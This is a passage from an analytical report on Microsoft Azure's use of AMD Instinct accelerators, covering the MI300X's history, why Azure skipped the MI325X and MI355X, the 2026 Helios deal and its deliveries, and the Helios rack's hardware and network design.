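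Microsoft was therefore much more important to AMD than AMD was to Microsoft. If AMD lost the account, it would lose nearly a third of its MI300X sales, while Microsoft could replace AMD's chips by buying about a fifth more from Nvidia, provided Nvidia could supply them. SemiAnalysis' *AMD 2.0* reports that Microsoft became disappointed with the MI300X in early 2024 and placed no follow-on orders.

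### The series since 2024

In early 2025 Microsoft also began using its existing MI300Xs to serve DeepSeek's models in Azure AI Foundry, a catalogue of models that customers can use without renting a machine. According to Microsoft's account, *Accelerating DeepSeek Inference with AMD MI300* (lupickup, 2025), the MI300X roughly matched Nvidia's H200 in the first tests on one machine and was faster after weeks of tuning by AMD and Microsoft's Bing team. The published test sent 500 requests, each with a 3,200-token prompt and an 800-token answer, with between 1 and 128 requests running at a time.

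That workload is much more realistic than the 8-token answers in the H200 comparison, and Nvidia's chip also ran with optimised kernels. However, both sides used the same open-source serving program, SGLang, so the H200 might do better with other software. Microsoft had not yet released all of its improvements, so outsiders could reproduce only part of the gain.

Supply was the other reason for choosing AMD. According to lupickup, MI300Xs were easier to get than high-end Nvidia chips in East US and Germany, so Microsoft could expand the DeepSeek service sooner. The second supplier provided extra capacity, as it should, but Microsoft had been turning customers away less than a year earlier, and spare MI300Xs during an Nvidia shortage suggest that customers and Microsoft's own teams still preferred Nvidia. In the same post, lupickup writes that a new model from Microsoft's MAI family would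 also run on the "MI300 pool".

Microsoft still sells the series in 2026, apparently in many more places. In February 2026 the independent price tracker CloudPrice's page *Standard ND96isr MI300X v5* listed prices for 17 regions, including Canada Central and two in the United States. The lowest was $48 an hour for the whole machine, or $6 per accelerator. In June another tracker's page, Cloud Mercato's *Standard_ND96is_MI300X_v5 by Microsoft Azure*, listed nine regions for a variant without the "r" in its name. Azure uses that letter for RDMA, the direct memory access that InfiniBand provides, so the variant is presumably the same server without the fast network, which would suit a customer whose model fits on one machine. With a one-year commitment, the cheapest region costs $3.84 per accelerator-hour.

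These figures are only a rough guide. In April 2026, Cloud Mercato's *Standard_ND96isr_MI300X_v5 by Microsoft Azure* listed the standard machine in only three regions, at $110 to $115 an hour, about twice what CloudPrice showed for most regions. A listed price also doesn't guarantee that a machine is available. When a reader of the DeepSeek R1 instructions asked which regions had the series, Lopez, one of the Microsoft contributors, recommended asking a Microsoft account representative.

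The machines' use in 2026 is harder to determine. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer models, and Microsoft does not appear to have published an account of its workloads since April 2025. AMD still supports outside customers. In July 2026, its *Using Instinct™ GPUs on Azure* offered guides to running MI300X clusters with Kubernetes and Slurm, two programs that distribute jobs among machines, and to serving models with vLLM, an open-source inference program. Inference is probably still the main use, because 1.5 TB of HBM is enough for many large open models and the chips are now too old to be an obvious choice for training new ones.

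## Why Azure largely passed over the MI325X and MI355X

AMD followed the MI300X with two more accelerators for eight-chip servers, the MI325X in late 2024 and the MI355X in June 2025. Microsoft seems to have bought few or none of either. Almost all the evidence comes from one research firm, SemiAnalysis, whose articles are inconsistent about when Microsoft stopped buying and whether it stopped completely.

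### Conflicting accounts from one firm

In April 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft had become disappointed with AMD in early 2024 and placed no further orders that year. It noted new interest in AMD's chips from OpenAI, which would use them through Oracle's cloud, and from a few other large customers, "but still not Microsoft". Two months later Chen and colleagues reported that Microsoft was ordering the MI355X, but only in low volumes. In July 2026 Shan, Nishball and Xie wrote in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that Microsoft had dropped AMD in 2023 and skipped both chips. They blamed unreliable HBM from Samsung and poor software.

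The 2023 date is hard to accept, and early 2024 seems more likely. AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, so Microsoft could hardly have learned much about its reliability in production by the end of that year. Azure made the chip generally available in May 2024, and Microsoft bought tens of thousands that year, according to the best-known estimate. Microsoft could have decided against a second order while the first was still arriving, because cloud providers order accelerators many months ahead.

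The descriptions "low volumes" and "skipped" are easier to reconcile. Microsoft may have cancelled the orders, or it may have bought a few servers for testing, which Shan and colleagues could reasonably ignore.

Another article from the firm, *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), says that Microsoft had put "enormous amounts of time and attention" into AMD's accelerators, as well as Nvidia's newest racks, for its largest customers, above all OpenAI. This is consistent with Microsoft having stopped buying AMD chips but kept tuning the ones it had, as it did for DeepSeek's models in early 2025. It seems inconsistent with Microsoft having abandoned AMD's accelerators two years earlier.

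All of these articles come from the same firm, so they do not corroborate each other. The reasons in them are the firm's, not Microsoft's or AMD's.

Customers almost certainly cannot rent an MI325X or MI355X from Azure. In September 2026 Microsoft's *AMD and Azure* listed the MI300X series as the only Instinct machines for AI training and inference. Microsoft's *Virtual Machine series* also named the MI300X as the only AMD accelerator in the deep-learning branch in July 2026, but it left out Nvidia's GB300, which Azure was already renting out, so an omission there proves little. Microsoft may still have some MI325Xs or MI355Xs for its own use, since it ran the MI200 for years without offering it to customers.

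### Faulty memory, weak software and a late chip

Unreliable memory is a bigger problem in a server than in a single chip. Each MI300X has eight stacks of HBM, so a server with eight MI300Xs has 64, and a model spread over all eight accelerators stops if any stack fails. If one stack in a thousand failed each year, about 6% of servers would be affected. Unreliable memory could explain why Microsoft did not order more MI300Xs, but it is a weaker explanation for passing over the MI355X, which came out a year and a half later with a newer type of memory.

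The complaint about software is better documented. According to SemiAnalysis, PyTorch's automated tests did not run on any MI300X until after December 2024, a year after the chip's launch. AMD's communication library took more than a year to support one of the three standard protocols on the MI300X, whereas Nvidia's next chips supported all three at launch. Bugs could go unnoticed for months because so few outside developers used ROCm.

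Microsoft was less exposed to AMD's bugs than most customers, because it ran few models and had AMD's engineers to help. It got GPT-4 Turbo working well enough for production. Still, every hour its own engineers spent on the bugs reduced the saving from buying the cheaper chip.

The MI325X came too late. AMD meant it to compete with Nvidia's H200 but began shipping it in the second quarter of 2025, about three quarters after the H200. By then Nvidia was already mass-producing its next generation, Blackwell. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD sold very few MI325Xs, so Microsoft was not unusual in passing it over. Microsoft's limited interest in the MI355X is harder to explain, because several of its competitors bought that chip.

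### Eight accelerators against 72

Blackwell came in ordinary eight-accelerator servers and in a rack called the GB200 NVL72, which has 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. Switches connect all 72 accelerators to one another over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link, so they form one scale-up domain. The MI355X still had a domain of eight, with direct links like those of the MI300X but 20% faster.

An accelerator in the GB200 rack can send data to the others at 900 GB/s. An MI355X can send data to another server at only 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s:

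900 GB/s ÷ 50 GB/s = 18

Chen and colleagues therefore expected all-to-all exchanges between servers to run at least 18 times slower on the MI355X. Within one server, the MI355X's seven links carry a total of about 538 GB/s in each direction, and Nvidia's advantage is less than twofold.

An operator can avoid the slow network by keeping each model within one server, and eight MI355Xs have enough memory for most models. But this leaves less memory per accelerator for users' requests when the model is a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek R1, which has 256 experts in each of its mixture-of-experts layers. With the model spread over 8 accelerators, each one holds 32 experts per layer, or about 82 GB of weights at 8 bits, compared with 4 experts per layer, or about 10 GB, when it is spread over 64. In a typical set-up each accelerator also keeps its own copy of the other weights, about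 17 GB, either way. Using 64 accelerators therefore frees about 72 GB on each for users' key-value caches, enough for 72 more simultaneous requests if each has 32,000 tokens of context and takes 1 GB.

Spreading a model's experts over more accelerators also saves time, because each accelerator has fewer weights to read at every step. The MI355X and the GB200's accelerators both read about 8 TB a second. At 50 tokens a second for each user, a step can last 20 milliseconds, long enough to read 160 GB. Weights take up 99 GB of that if each accelerator holds 32 experts per layer, leaving 61 GB for caches, but only 27 GB if it holds 4.

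| Speed for each user | Users per accelerator, 8 MI355Xs in one server | Users per accelerator, 64 accelerators in a GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens a second | about 190 | about 160 |
| 50 tokens a second | about 60 | about 130 |
| 100 tokens a second | none | about 50 |

These figures are upper limits because they count only memory. Arithmetic and communication would lower all of them. At the slowest speed, memory capacity sets the limit, and the MI355X serves more users per accelerator because it has 288 GB, against about 186 GB for each accelerator in the rack. At 50 tokens a second, the rack serves twice as many users per accelerator as the MI355X server. At 100, the MI355X server can't read its weights fast enough to keep up.

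An AMD customer could instead spread the experts over 64 MI355Xs in eight servers, but the network between the servers is too slow. R1 represents each token as 7,168 numbers and sends them to eight experts in each of 58 layers. At one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, that is about 10 MB per token. An accelerator serving 130 users therefore has to send 1.3 GB at every step. This takes about 1.4 milliseconds in the GB200 rack. Among the MI355Xs, seven eighths of the data has to cross between servers, which takes about 23 milliseconds, more than the time allowed for the whole step.

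Software can hide much of this delay by sending each token once to a server, rather than once to every expert there, and by keeping the accelerators computing while data is in transit. Much of the work to make this practical had been done for Nvidia's chips. In June 2025 Chen and colleagues had not yet seen a public ROCm version of DeepEP, a widely used library for exchanging data between experts. They also reported that Meta, OpenAI and xAI wanted AMD to improve its support for running a model on 16 or more accelerators.

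The MI355X was weakest at running large mixture-of-experts models that have to answer quickly. OpenAI, Azure's biggest AI customer, developed frontier models that may have been of this kind, though it keeps their designs secret. Chen and colleagues also reported that Microsoft was leaning towards deploying the next generation, the MI400 series, which would give AMD a 72-accelerator domain for the first time. If that is right, Microsoft had not given up on AMD and was probably waiting for a bigger domain.

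### The case for buying the MI355X anyway

For smaller models the MI355X looked like a good buy. A model with 70 billion weights fits on one accelerator and gains little from a large domain. At the cost of ownership that Chen and colleagues estimated, the MI355X needed to do only two thirds as much work as Nvidia's eight-accelerator B200 server to break even with it. On paper it was slightly faster than the B200 at 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and it had 288 GB of memory to the B200's 180 GB. It could also be air-cooled, which suited the many older data centres that large cloud companies own.

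Some of this advantage was short-lived. Nvidia's B300, which followed the B200, matched the MI355X's memory and was 1.3 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic while using 200 watts less power.

Other companies still bought the MI355X. Oracle planned to deploy 30,000, and in October 2025 AMD (2025) named it the first hyperscaler (very large cloud provider) to deploy the chip. Chen and colleagues expected Meta to buy it too, and reported that xAI would use AMD's new systems for production inference and that Amazon was making its first serious purchase of AMD accelerators. They called Microsoft the only hyperscaler still holding back, although they also reported that Google was still only in talks.

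These orders are weaker evidence of customer demand than they look, because AMD had made them much less risky for the buyers. It had agreed to rent back a significant share of the capacity from Amazon, Oracle and several smaller cloud companies for its own software development. For some of the smaller ones, it also promised to rent whatever they could not sell. Oracle's order of 30,000 was also less than a third of the number of MI300Xs that Microsoft is thought to have bought in 2024.

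### What Azure installed instead

Azure mostly bought more Nvidia accelerators instead. In 2025 it began renting out GB200 racks as the ND GB200 v6 series, and Microsoft emphasised that all 72 accelerators in a rack shared one NVLink domain. Azure then built a large cluster of GB300 racks for OpenAI, each with 72 accelerators divided among 18 virtual machines. Microsoft says these racks are connected to each other at 800 Gb/s per accelerator, twice the rate for the GB200 and the MI355X.

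In Microsoft's tests, a GB200 rack running a 70-billion-weight Llama model produced more than 860,000 tokens a second, nine times as many as a rack of its H100 machines. Microsoft reported 1.1 million for a GB300 rack. The model fits on a single accelerator, so these results provide little evidence of how much a large domain helps. Part of the ninefold gain also comes from packing more accelerators into each rack.

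Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's site for OpenAI in Arizona had about 130,000 Nvidia accelerators in four buildings, two of which opened with GB200s in 2025. Microsoft was also building much larger data centres, called Fairwater, with room for more than 150,000 GB200 accelerators in a single building. One such building would hold more accelerators than all the MI300Xs Microsoft is estimated to have bought in 2024. The first phase of the Fairwater site in Wisconsin was not yet running in November 2025.

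Microsoft also rented capacity from smaller cloud companies. TechRadar's *Microsoft just got its hands on 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips* links the chips to $33 billion in spending on such companies. That is $330,000 per chip, far more than an accelerator costs, so the money must also pay for things such as buildings, power and years of operation.

Changes in Microsoft's business may have mattered as much as any feature of AMD's chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a sharp slowdown after mid-2024, in which Microsoft stopped leasing new data centres and paused more than 3.5 gigawatts of planned capacity. OpenAI, meanwhile, signed large contracts with Oracle and others. Microsoft had less use for a second supplier while it was cutting back on construction, and OpenAI could now get AMD accelerators from Oracle. But Microsoft kept buying Nvidia's racks throughout, so the slowdown more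 plausibly explains a smaller AMD order than the lack of one.

Microsoft also had its own accelerator. Omdia estimated that 200,000 units of the first version, Maia 100, were in operation, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that Microsoft didn't make it in high volume or use it in production. They attribute this to its design, which predates the generative AI boom and has too little memory bandwidth for inference. In January 2026 Microsoft introduced Maia 200, a successor built for inference, and began installing it in Azure.

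## The July 2026 agreement and what has been delivered

Microsoft and AMD announced their agreement on 20 July 2026, three days before the event where AMD launched Helios. Microsoft will run Helios racks in Azure, rent out two new series of virtual machines with AMD's latest server processor, EPYC Venice, and make more use of AMD's networking chips. In November AMD said that Microsoft's first racks were running, but Azure customers still could not rent one in early December.

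### Helios for inference

AMD (2026) said in its version of the announcement that Microsoft would use the racks for inference with frontier models, the most capable models from the leading developers. It listed three uses: Microsoft's own work, the work of its AI customers, and Azure's AI services. So some customers will rent Helios machines and run their own software on them. Others will pick a model from Microsoft's Foundry catalogue and let Microsoft run it, perhaps without knowing which chip it uses.

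The virtual machines for rent are the ND MI455X v7 series. Microsoft intends them for reasoning, search and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps. Its post does not give each virtual machine's price, memory or number of accelerators.

Helios has 18 trays, each with one CPU and four MI455Xs, according to *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Morgan, 2026), an article on the trade site The Next Platform. Azure already splits each of Nvidia's 72-accelerator GB300 racks into 18 virtual machines. If it does the same with Helios, each virtual machine will have four accelerators and 1,728 GB of HBM, slightly more memory than the eight accelerators in an ND MI300X v5 have together.

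AMD also sells Helios for training, and says in its announcement that model builders can "train and serve" models on AMD hardware in Azure. But both AMD and Microsoft mention only inference when they describe Microsoft's Helios deployment. Inference is the safer start for a new kind of rack. When one accelerator fails during a large training run, the whole job usually stops and restarts from its last saved state, whereas an inference service loses only the requests on the affected machines. Microsoft also has two years of experience with inference on the MI300X, and much less with training on AMD's chips.

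### HDv2 and HXv2

The two other series have Venice processors and no accelerators. These are the specifications Microsoft gave in July:

| | HDv2 | HXv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Data preparation, search, reinforcement learning, coordinating agents | Chip design, engineering and scientific simulation |
| Processor cores | Nearly 500 | 176, at more than 5 GHz |
| Memory | 4 TB | Nearly 2 TB or 4 TB |
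| Network | 400 Gb/s through Azure Boost | 800 Gb/s InfiniBand |

HDv2 is for the ordinary computing that surrounds an AI model. For example, an agent asked to repair a program writes its code on an accelerator, but that code usually runs on a CPU. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, can require a huge number of such runs. If the CPUs can't keep up, expensive accelerators sit idle.

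Each Venice processor has up to 256 cores, so an HDv2 machine is almost certainly a server with two of them, minus a few cores that Azure keeps for managing the machine. By 12 November the specification had changed slightly, to over 500 cores and 3.8 TB of memory. In the same post, Microsoft (2026) reports a test in which a server with two Venice processors prepared 1.3 TB of training data in about 37 minutes, compared with about 73 minutes for the next-best configuration. The test used a preproduction AMD system, so the result is only a projection of HDv2's performance.

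HXv2 has fewer but faster cores, which suits the simulations engineers run to find mistakes in a chip's logic before it goes to the factory. Each step of a simulation depends on the one before, so the work is hard to divide among many cores. Simulations also benefit from a large cache, the fast memory inside the processor. AMD's 3D V-Cache stacks extra cache on the processor, and Microsoft says each HXv2 core can use 50% more cache than a core in the 2023 HX series.

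AMD itself rents HX machines. Mark Papermaster, its chief technology officer, says in Microsoft's post that AMD's engineers depend on them to design future EPYC and Instinct chips. Nvidia will also benefit from HXv2 because it supplies the InfiniBand.

### Only the ND series runs on Helios

Microsoft's announcement links Helios only to the ND MI455X v7 series, but some press reports, including The Stack (2026), wrongly said that Helios racks would power all three new series. The mistake is easy to make because Microsoft introduced Helios and the new EPYC processors together and wrote that "these technologies will power three upcoming Azure offerings", without specifying at that point which would power what. In a companion post, AMD (2026) also treats the EPYC machines as a separate part of the agreement, and SiliconANGLE connected Helios with the right series.

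The specifications also rule it out for HDv2. A Helios tray has one 256-core CPU, so a virtual machine with nearly 500 cores would need two trays, but Azure's virtual machines run within a single server. HXv2 would fit by core count, but it needs the extra cache and high clock speed. Renting out a Helios tray for chip design would also leave four costly accelerators idle.

The error could mislead anyone following the deliveries, because Microsoft can launch both CPU series without having received any Helios racks. A preview of HDv2 is therefore not evidence of progress with Helios.

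### Pensando DPUs and Azure Boost

Besides running customers' programs, a cloud server has to check network traffic against security rules, translate virtual addresses into physical ones, and make storage elsewhere in the data centre look like a local disk. If the CPU does all this, Azure has fewer cores to rent out. A data processing unit (DPU) is a separate chip that takes over this work. AMD's DPUs come from Pensando, a company it bought in 2022. Azure Boost, Microsoft's own system for the same purpose, combines special hardware with software.

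Microsoft was already a large user of Pensando chips, and "perhaps the dominant deployer" of them, according to Morgan. Under the agreement, it will use them in the network that connects its AMD accelerators across racks, and in "select Azure services", which AMD does not name. The first use partly follows from buying Helios, since the rack comes with Pensando networking, but it is still a change for Azure, whose MI300X machines use InfiniBand. Morgan has "no doubt" that the network between Helios racks will be Ethernet.

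The plan for Azure Boost is vaguer. AMD writes that the companies are integrating it with AMD's chips to improve networking and "connection processing" across Azure. Morgan thinks this means Microsoft is moving the Azure Boost software to Pensando DPUs. If so, Microsoft would be rewriting its network and storage functions in P4, a language for programming how network chips handle data. AMD's DPUs would take over a job for which Microsoft had created its own DPU by November 2024, possibly in many servers with no other AMD parts.

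A more modest reading is that the Pensando chips set up and track connections while Microsoft's hardware does the rest. The phrase "connection processing" fits this reading better, but it is weak evidence. Tech Wire Asia (2026) notes that the companies have not disclosed how they will deploy each component.

### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company gave a price or a quantity, though AMD described the deployment as "at scale". Kampman (2026) wrote on the day of the announcement, in *Microsoft will deploy AMD’s Helios rack-scale AI accelerator ‘at scale’ on Azure*, that it was unclear how much AMD computing capacity Microsoft was buying. The Stack asked Microsoft for the number of racks or the planned power capacity, but had no clear answer when it published.

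They also did not say where the racks would go or which customers would use them. However, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Lisa Su told analysts in November that AMD knew which data centres its GPUs were going to.

The most important omission from the public texts may be a minimum purchase. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft has promised to buy a fixed number of racks or has only ordered a first batch. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft did not reorder the MI300X, and nothing published in July rules out the same outcome this time.

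### Estimating the size of the order

In the best-known estimate, Morgan expects the Helios order to be worth between $5 billion and $10 billion and to cover "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs. He does not explain how he reached either figure.

They can be checked against each other with a reported price for the rack. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, puts it at $5 million to $5.5 million, or about $69,000 to $76,000 for each of the 72 GPUs with its share of everything else in the rack. The smallest order pairs the low budget with the high price, and the largest does the opposite:

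$5 billion ÷ $5.5 million × 72 ≈ 65,000 GPUs

$10 billion ÷ $5 million × 72 = 144,000 GPUs

At the reported price, the money would buy about 65,000 to 145,000 GPUs, in 900 to 2,000 racks. "Hundreds of thousands" should mean at least 200,000, which would cost $14 billion to $15 billion. Both of Morgan's figures can be right only if Microsoft pays much less than the reported price. At $10 billion for 200,000 GPUs, a rack would cost $3.6 million, a discount of roughly 30%, which a buyer of Microsoft's size might get. At $5 billion, a rack would cost $1.8 million, which is hard to believe.

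If the budget is about right, the lower GPU count is more likely. But the budget is a guess, and Mujtaba's price may not be what a hyperscaler pays.

Even the lower count would be large compared with Microsoft's past orders from AMD. Together, 65,000 MI455Xs would have 28 petabytes of HBM, and 144,000 would have 62 petabytes. All the MI300-series chips that Omdia estimates Microsoft bought in 2024 have about 18 petabytes.

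The order looks smaller beside the rest of Microsoft's spending. The Stack reports capital expenditure of $31.9 billion in one quarter of early 2026, with about two thirds, or some $21 billion, going on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. An order of $5 billion to $10 billion equals roughly 25% to 50% of that $21 billion, and Microsoft will presumably spread the cost over several quarters. The highest count, 144,000 GPUs, is also below the number of Nvidia accelerators that Microsoft planned for one of its Fairwater buildings, although an MI455X is more powerful than the GB200s in that plan.

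### Who will use the racks

SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI will be the main user of Helios in Azure. Microsoft and OpenAI have not confirmed this, and AMD's announcement refers only to "AI customers".

The guess is reasonable because Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on the MI300X, and OpenAI's engineers are already working on the new chip. According to *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD's account of its July event, AMD and OpenAI are tuning "GPT-class" workloads for the MI455X and Helios with Triton, OpenAI's language for writing kernels. The finished work should be useful wherever the racks are installed, including in Azure.

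On the other hand, OpenAI has its own agreement with AMD and can get Helios racks through other clouds. Microsoft could use the full capacity of its racks to serve its own MAI models or open models in Foundry. AMD lists Microsoft and OpenAI separately as Helios customers, but a rack that Microsoft owns and OpenAI uses could reasonably count for both.

### Deliveries up to December 2026

In May 2026, before Microsoft's announcement, AMD's Lisa Su publicly said she expected "initial volume" of Helios in the third quarter, a significant increase in the fourth and further growth in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Stack. SemiAnalysis had been more pessimistic early in the year, reporting manufacturing delays that would limit AMD to samples and low volumes in 2026, with mass production only in 2027.

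AMD's public statements about the Helios schedule were consistent. In the July announcement, AMD promised shipments to Microsoft and other customers in the second half of the year. A few days later, it said that Helios was in full production and would ship in the coming months (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). In its second-quarter results on 4 August, AMD (2026) quoted Su as saying that Helios "begins to ramp" in the second half.

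The first news of racks in use came with the third-quarter results on 3 November. Su told analysts that AMD had started shipping the MI455X in volume during the quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online. Blackwood (2026) also reports in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* that all five were running workloads on them.

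AMD has therefore almost certainly delivered some racks to Microsoft. The press accounts all rely on AMD's statements, but a false statement to investors about named customers would be easy to expose and legally risky. The number of racks and their use are much less clear. Su spoke of "volume" for the chips but only of "first" racks, and finished chips still have to be installed in trays and then in racks that pass testing. "Running workloads" could mean that Microsoft's racks are serving users' requests, or that engineers are still checking that the models run properly. Meta was "testing and validating workloads" on Helios in July, well before any large deployment.

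The November results are therefore also consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast, which included the possibility of low volumes in 2026. A few racks at each of five customers would be low volume. The disagreement is about the fourth quarter, when Su expected Helios deployments to rise substantially as HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others began shipping systems. AMD will report that quarter's results in early 2027.

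AMD's revenue forecast gives a rough idea of how large that rise could be. *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026), a report in a Chinese business daily, puts the fourth-quarter forecast at about $17 billion, $3.6 billion more than in the third. If the whole increase came from Helios at the reported price, it would pay for 660 to 725 racks, or around 50,000 GPUs, across all customers.

The true number could be lower, because some of the increase will come from server CPUs, whose sales were growing fast. It could also be higher, because AMD does not necessarily receive the full price of a rack that a partner builds, and falling sales of older accelerators could hide part of the growth in Helios. Even so, if Microsoft ordered 65,000 GPUs or more, most of them will probably arrive in 2027, because it has to share the fourth quarter's output with at least four other large customers.

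This fits with Morgan's claim in July that AMD and Nvidia had long since sold every GPU they could make for the rest of 2026. If he is right, any racks that reach Microsoft this year must come from an order it placed well before the announcement. Su said on a call in November that AMD had been planning jointly with its customers for 2027, including the buildings and the power. An analyst on that call put the planned AMD deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts across all customers.

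### What Azure customers can rent

The ND MI455X v7 series does not appear to be on sale or in preview in early December 2026, and Azure's documentation, where a specification would normally appear, seems to have no page for it. In July Microsoft gave neither a date nor a list of regions. On 12 November, nine days after Su said that Microsoft's racks were online, Microsoft still described the MI455X as "coming to Azure". Both statements could be true if Microsoft is using the racks internally and has not yet opened them to customers.

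The same November post describes work with AMD on power, cooling and networking so that the system will fit Azure's data centres "without retrofitting". It calls Helios a "reference design", a blueprint that buyers can adapt, so Azure's version may differ from the standard rack.

The MI300X had a customer preview on launch day, but the MI455X still has none more than four months after its launch. The longer wait is not necessarily a sign of trouble, because the MI300X went into a server that Azure already knew well, whereas Helios is AMD's first rack of its kind. The Stack also describes Azure as short of capacity, and Microsoft may want the first racks for itself, as it seems to have done with the MI300X.

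The CPU machines are further along. Customers can now ask to join a preview of HDv2, which Microsoft says makes Azure the first cloud to offer access to Venice. *Ignite 2026* (Kishan, 2026), a summary of Microsoft's announcements at its November conference, also lists two general-purpose Venice series in preview, DHasv8 and EHasv8. Su expects cloud providers to roll out Venice machines more widely in early 2027. Microsoft does not seem to have given a date for HXv2.

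For now, anyone who wants an AMD accelerator for AI in Azure gets an MI300X. Microsoft offers it as a virtual machine or through Foundry Managed Compute, which AMD recommended to businesses in its July announcement. In Foundry, the customer picks an open model, and Microsoft installs and maintains the software and bills by the GPU-hour. In tests by the research firm Signal65, which Microsoft cites, new deployments were ready to answer requests in 14 to 24 minutes. Getting access is much easier than in 2024, when customers queued for a whole machine, but the chip is three years old.

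Helios may also face competition from Microsoft itself by the time it is on sale. At the November conference, Microsoft introduced Maia 300, the next version of its inference accelerator, in systems of up to 96 accelerators. Kishan writes that Microsoft expects it to produce 40% more tokens per watt than "leading GPU-based systems", without naming them. Microsoft will be able to choose among Maia, Helios and Nvidia's racks for each of its own services, so AMD will have to compete for that work even after the Helios racks are installed.

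## How a Helios rack works

A Helios rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet 1.2 m wide, about twice the width of an ordinary server rack. It holds 18 compute trays, nine above and nine below a group of six switch trays. Each compute tray has four MI455X accelerators and one EPYC Venice CPU. Each switch tray has two Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Ethernet switch chips. Copper cables at the back of the rack connect every accelerator to every switch chip, so all 72 accelerators form one scale-up domain.

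The connectors for this network, power and coolant are all at the back of the tray and engage when a technician pushes it in. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*, a compute tray weighs 77 kg, and pushing it in takes about as much force as lifting 120 kg. AMD (2026) rates each MI455X at up to 2,500 watts, so the accelerators in a rack can draw 180 kilowatts on their own.

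### The MI455X

An MI455X consists of twelve dies and twelve stacks of memory in one package. Eight of the dies do the arithmetic, and TSMC makes them on its 2-nanometre process. AMD stacks four of these on each of two larger base dies, which hold the shared cache and connect to the memory. The last two dies handle communication with the rest of the rack. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* puts the total at 320 billion transistors, more than five times as many as in the MI250X that Microsoft used in 2022.

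*AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) reports that each compute die has 34 processing blocks, two of which AMD disables. That leaves 32 working blocks per die and 256 per accelerator. Chipmakers commonly include spare blocks so they can still sell a die with a small defect.

The memory is HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, in stacks of 36 GB. Twelve stacks make 432 GB. Each stack has 2,048 data lines, twice as many as in the previous generation, and each line carries about 7.6 gigabits a second:

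12 × 2,048 × 7.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 23,300 GB/s

Shan and colleagues note that AMD had advertised 19.6 TB/s in 2025, or 6.4 gigabits a second per line. The 19% increase since then raises decode speed by the same proportion. For a single user of a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits, the limit is now about 166 tokens a second, up from 38 on the MI300X.

AMD increased the speed of low-precision arithmetic even more. The MI455X is rated at 5,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 20,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 40,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The calculation that gave a batch of roughly 250 users for the MI300X gives about 215 for the MI455X at 16 bits and about 430 at 8 bits. Above these sizes, arithmetic, rather than reading the weights from memory, limits speed. An operator who cannot fill batches that large will see the extra 8-bit speed mainly in prefill and training.

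The MI455X may also let clouds such as Microsoft's run a model from the same 4-bit weights on AMD and Nvidia accelerators. The MI355X does not support Nvidia's 4-bit format, which preserves a model's quality better than AMD's. Shan and colleagues found in AMD's published code that the MI455X can process Nvidia's format directly. Microsoft would still have to check that the answers were equally good, because the kernels would differ.

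### A message between two accelerators

When an MI455X accelerator sends a token's data to an expert on another accelerator, its circuits split the data into pieces and spread them over its 36 links, so the software does not have to account for the rack's wiring. Each piece travels through a copper cable to one of the 12 switch chips, which sends it through another cable to the receiving accelerator. That accelerator writes the piece to its own memory.

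Every piece passes through exactly one switch, even when the two accelerators are in the same tray. A link has two lanes, each carrying 200 gigabits a second in each direction. The bandwidth of the whole network follows from that:

- Each accelerator has 36 × 2 = 72 lanes, which carry 72 × 200 Gb/s = 14.4 Tb/s, or 1.8 TB/s, each way. AMD advertises 3.6 TB/s because it counts both directions.
- The 72 lanes divide evenly among the 12 switches, so six run to each. They carry 1.2 Tb/s, or 150 GB/s, each way.
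- Each switch uses 72 × 6 = 432 lanes. A Tomahawk 6 has 512, so 80 are left idle.
- The whole rack has 72 × 1.8 TB/s ≈ 130 TB/s each way, or the 260 TB/s that AMD advertises.

Each accelerator has four times the total bandwidth of an MI300X, but the bandwidth between any two accelerators increases by much more. In an MI300X server, a direct 64 GB/s link connects each pair, and other pairs cannot use its capacity. In Helios, an accelerator can use all 1.8 TB/s to send data to one other accelerator if both are otherwise idle. Sending 1 GB takes about 16 milliseconds over the MI300X's direct link and 0.6 milliseconds in a Helios rack.

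This flexibility is one reason AMD gives in its white paper for sending all traffic through switches. A network with some direct links would also have fast and slow routes, which would complicate scheduling work. But even neighbouring GPUs have to communicate through a switch, which adds delay to the small messages that are common in decode. AMD calls the network low-latency, but the white paper does not include a latency measurement.

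AMD also describes the rack's 31 TB of HBM as shared memory. A program on one accelerator can read and write the memory of any other by address. However, an accelerator reads its own HBM at 23.3 TB/s and can fetch data from the others at only 1.8 TB/s, about a thirteenth as fast. ServeTheHome considers remote access fast enough to be viable. For decode, operators will still want each accelerator to store the weights it uses and send only the tokens' data across the network.

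### Retimers and flyover cables

At 200 gigabits a second, a signal weakens quickly in copper. Shan and colleagues report that a Helios rack needs over 550 retimers, chips that read a degraded signal and send on a clean copy. Broadcom also makes the retimers, which sit in the switch trays. Shan and colleagues attribute the need for them to weak transmitter and receiver circuits in the MI455X, and suggest the circuits may be weak because AMD designed the chip's lanes to handle several protocols at different speeds. The retimers add to the rack's cost and power use, and technicians have to tune them when they start it up.

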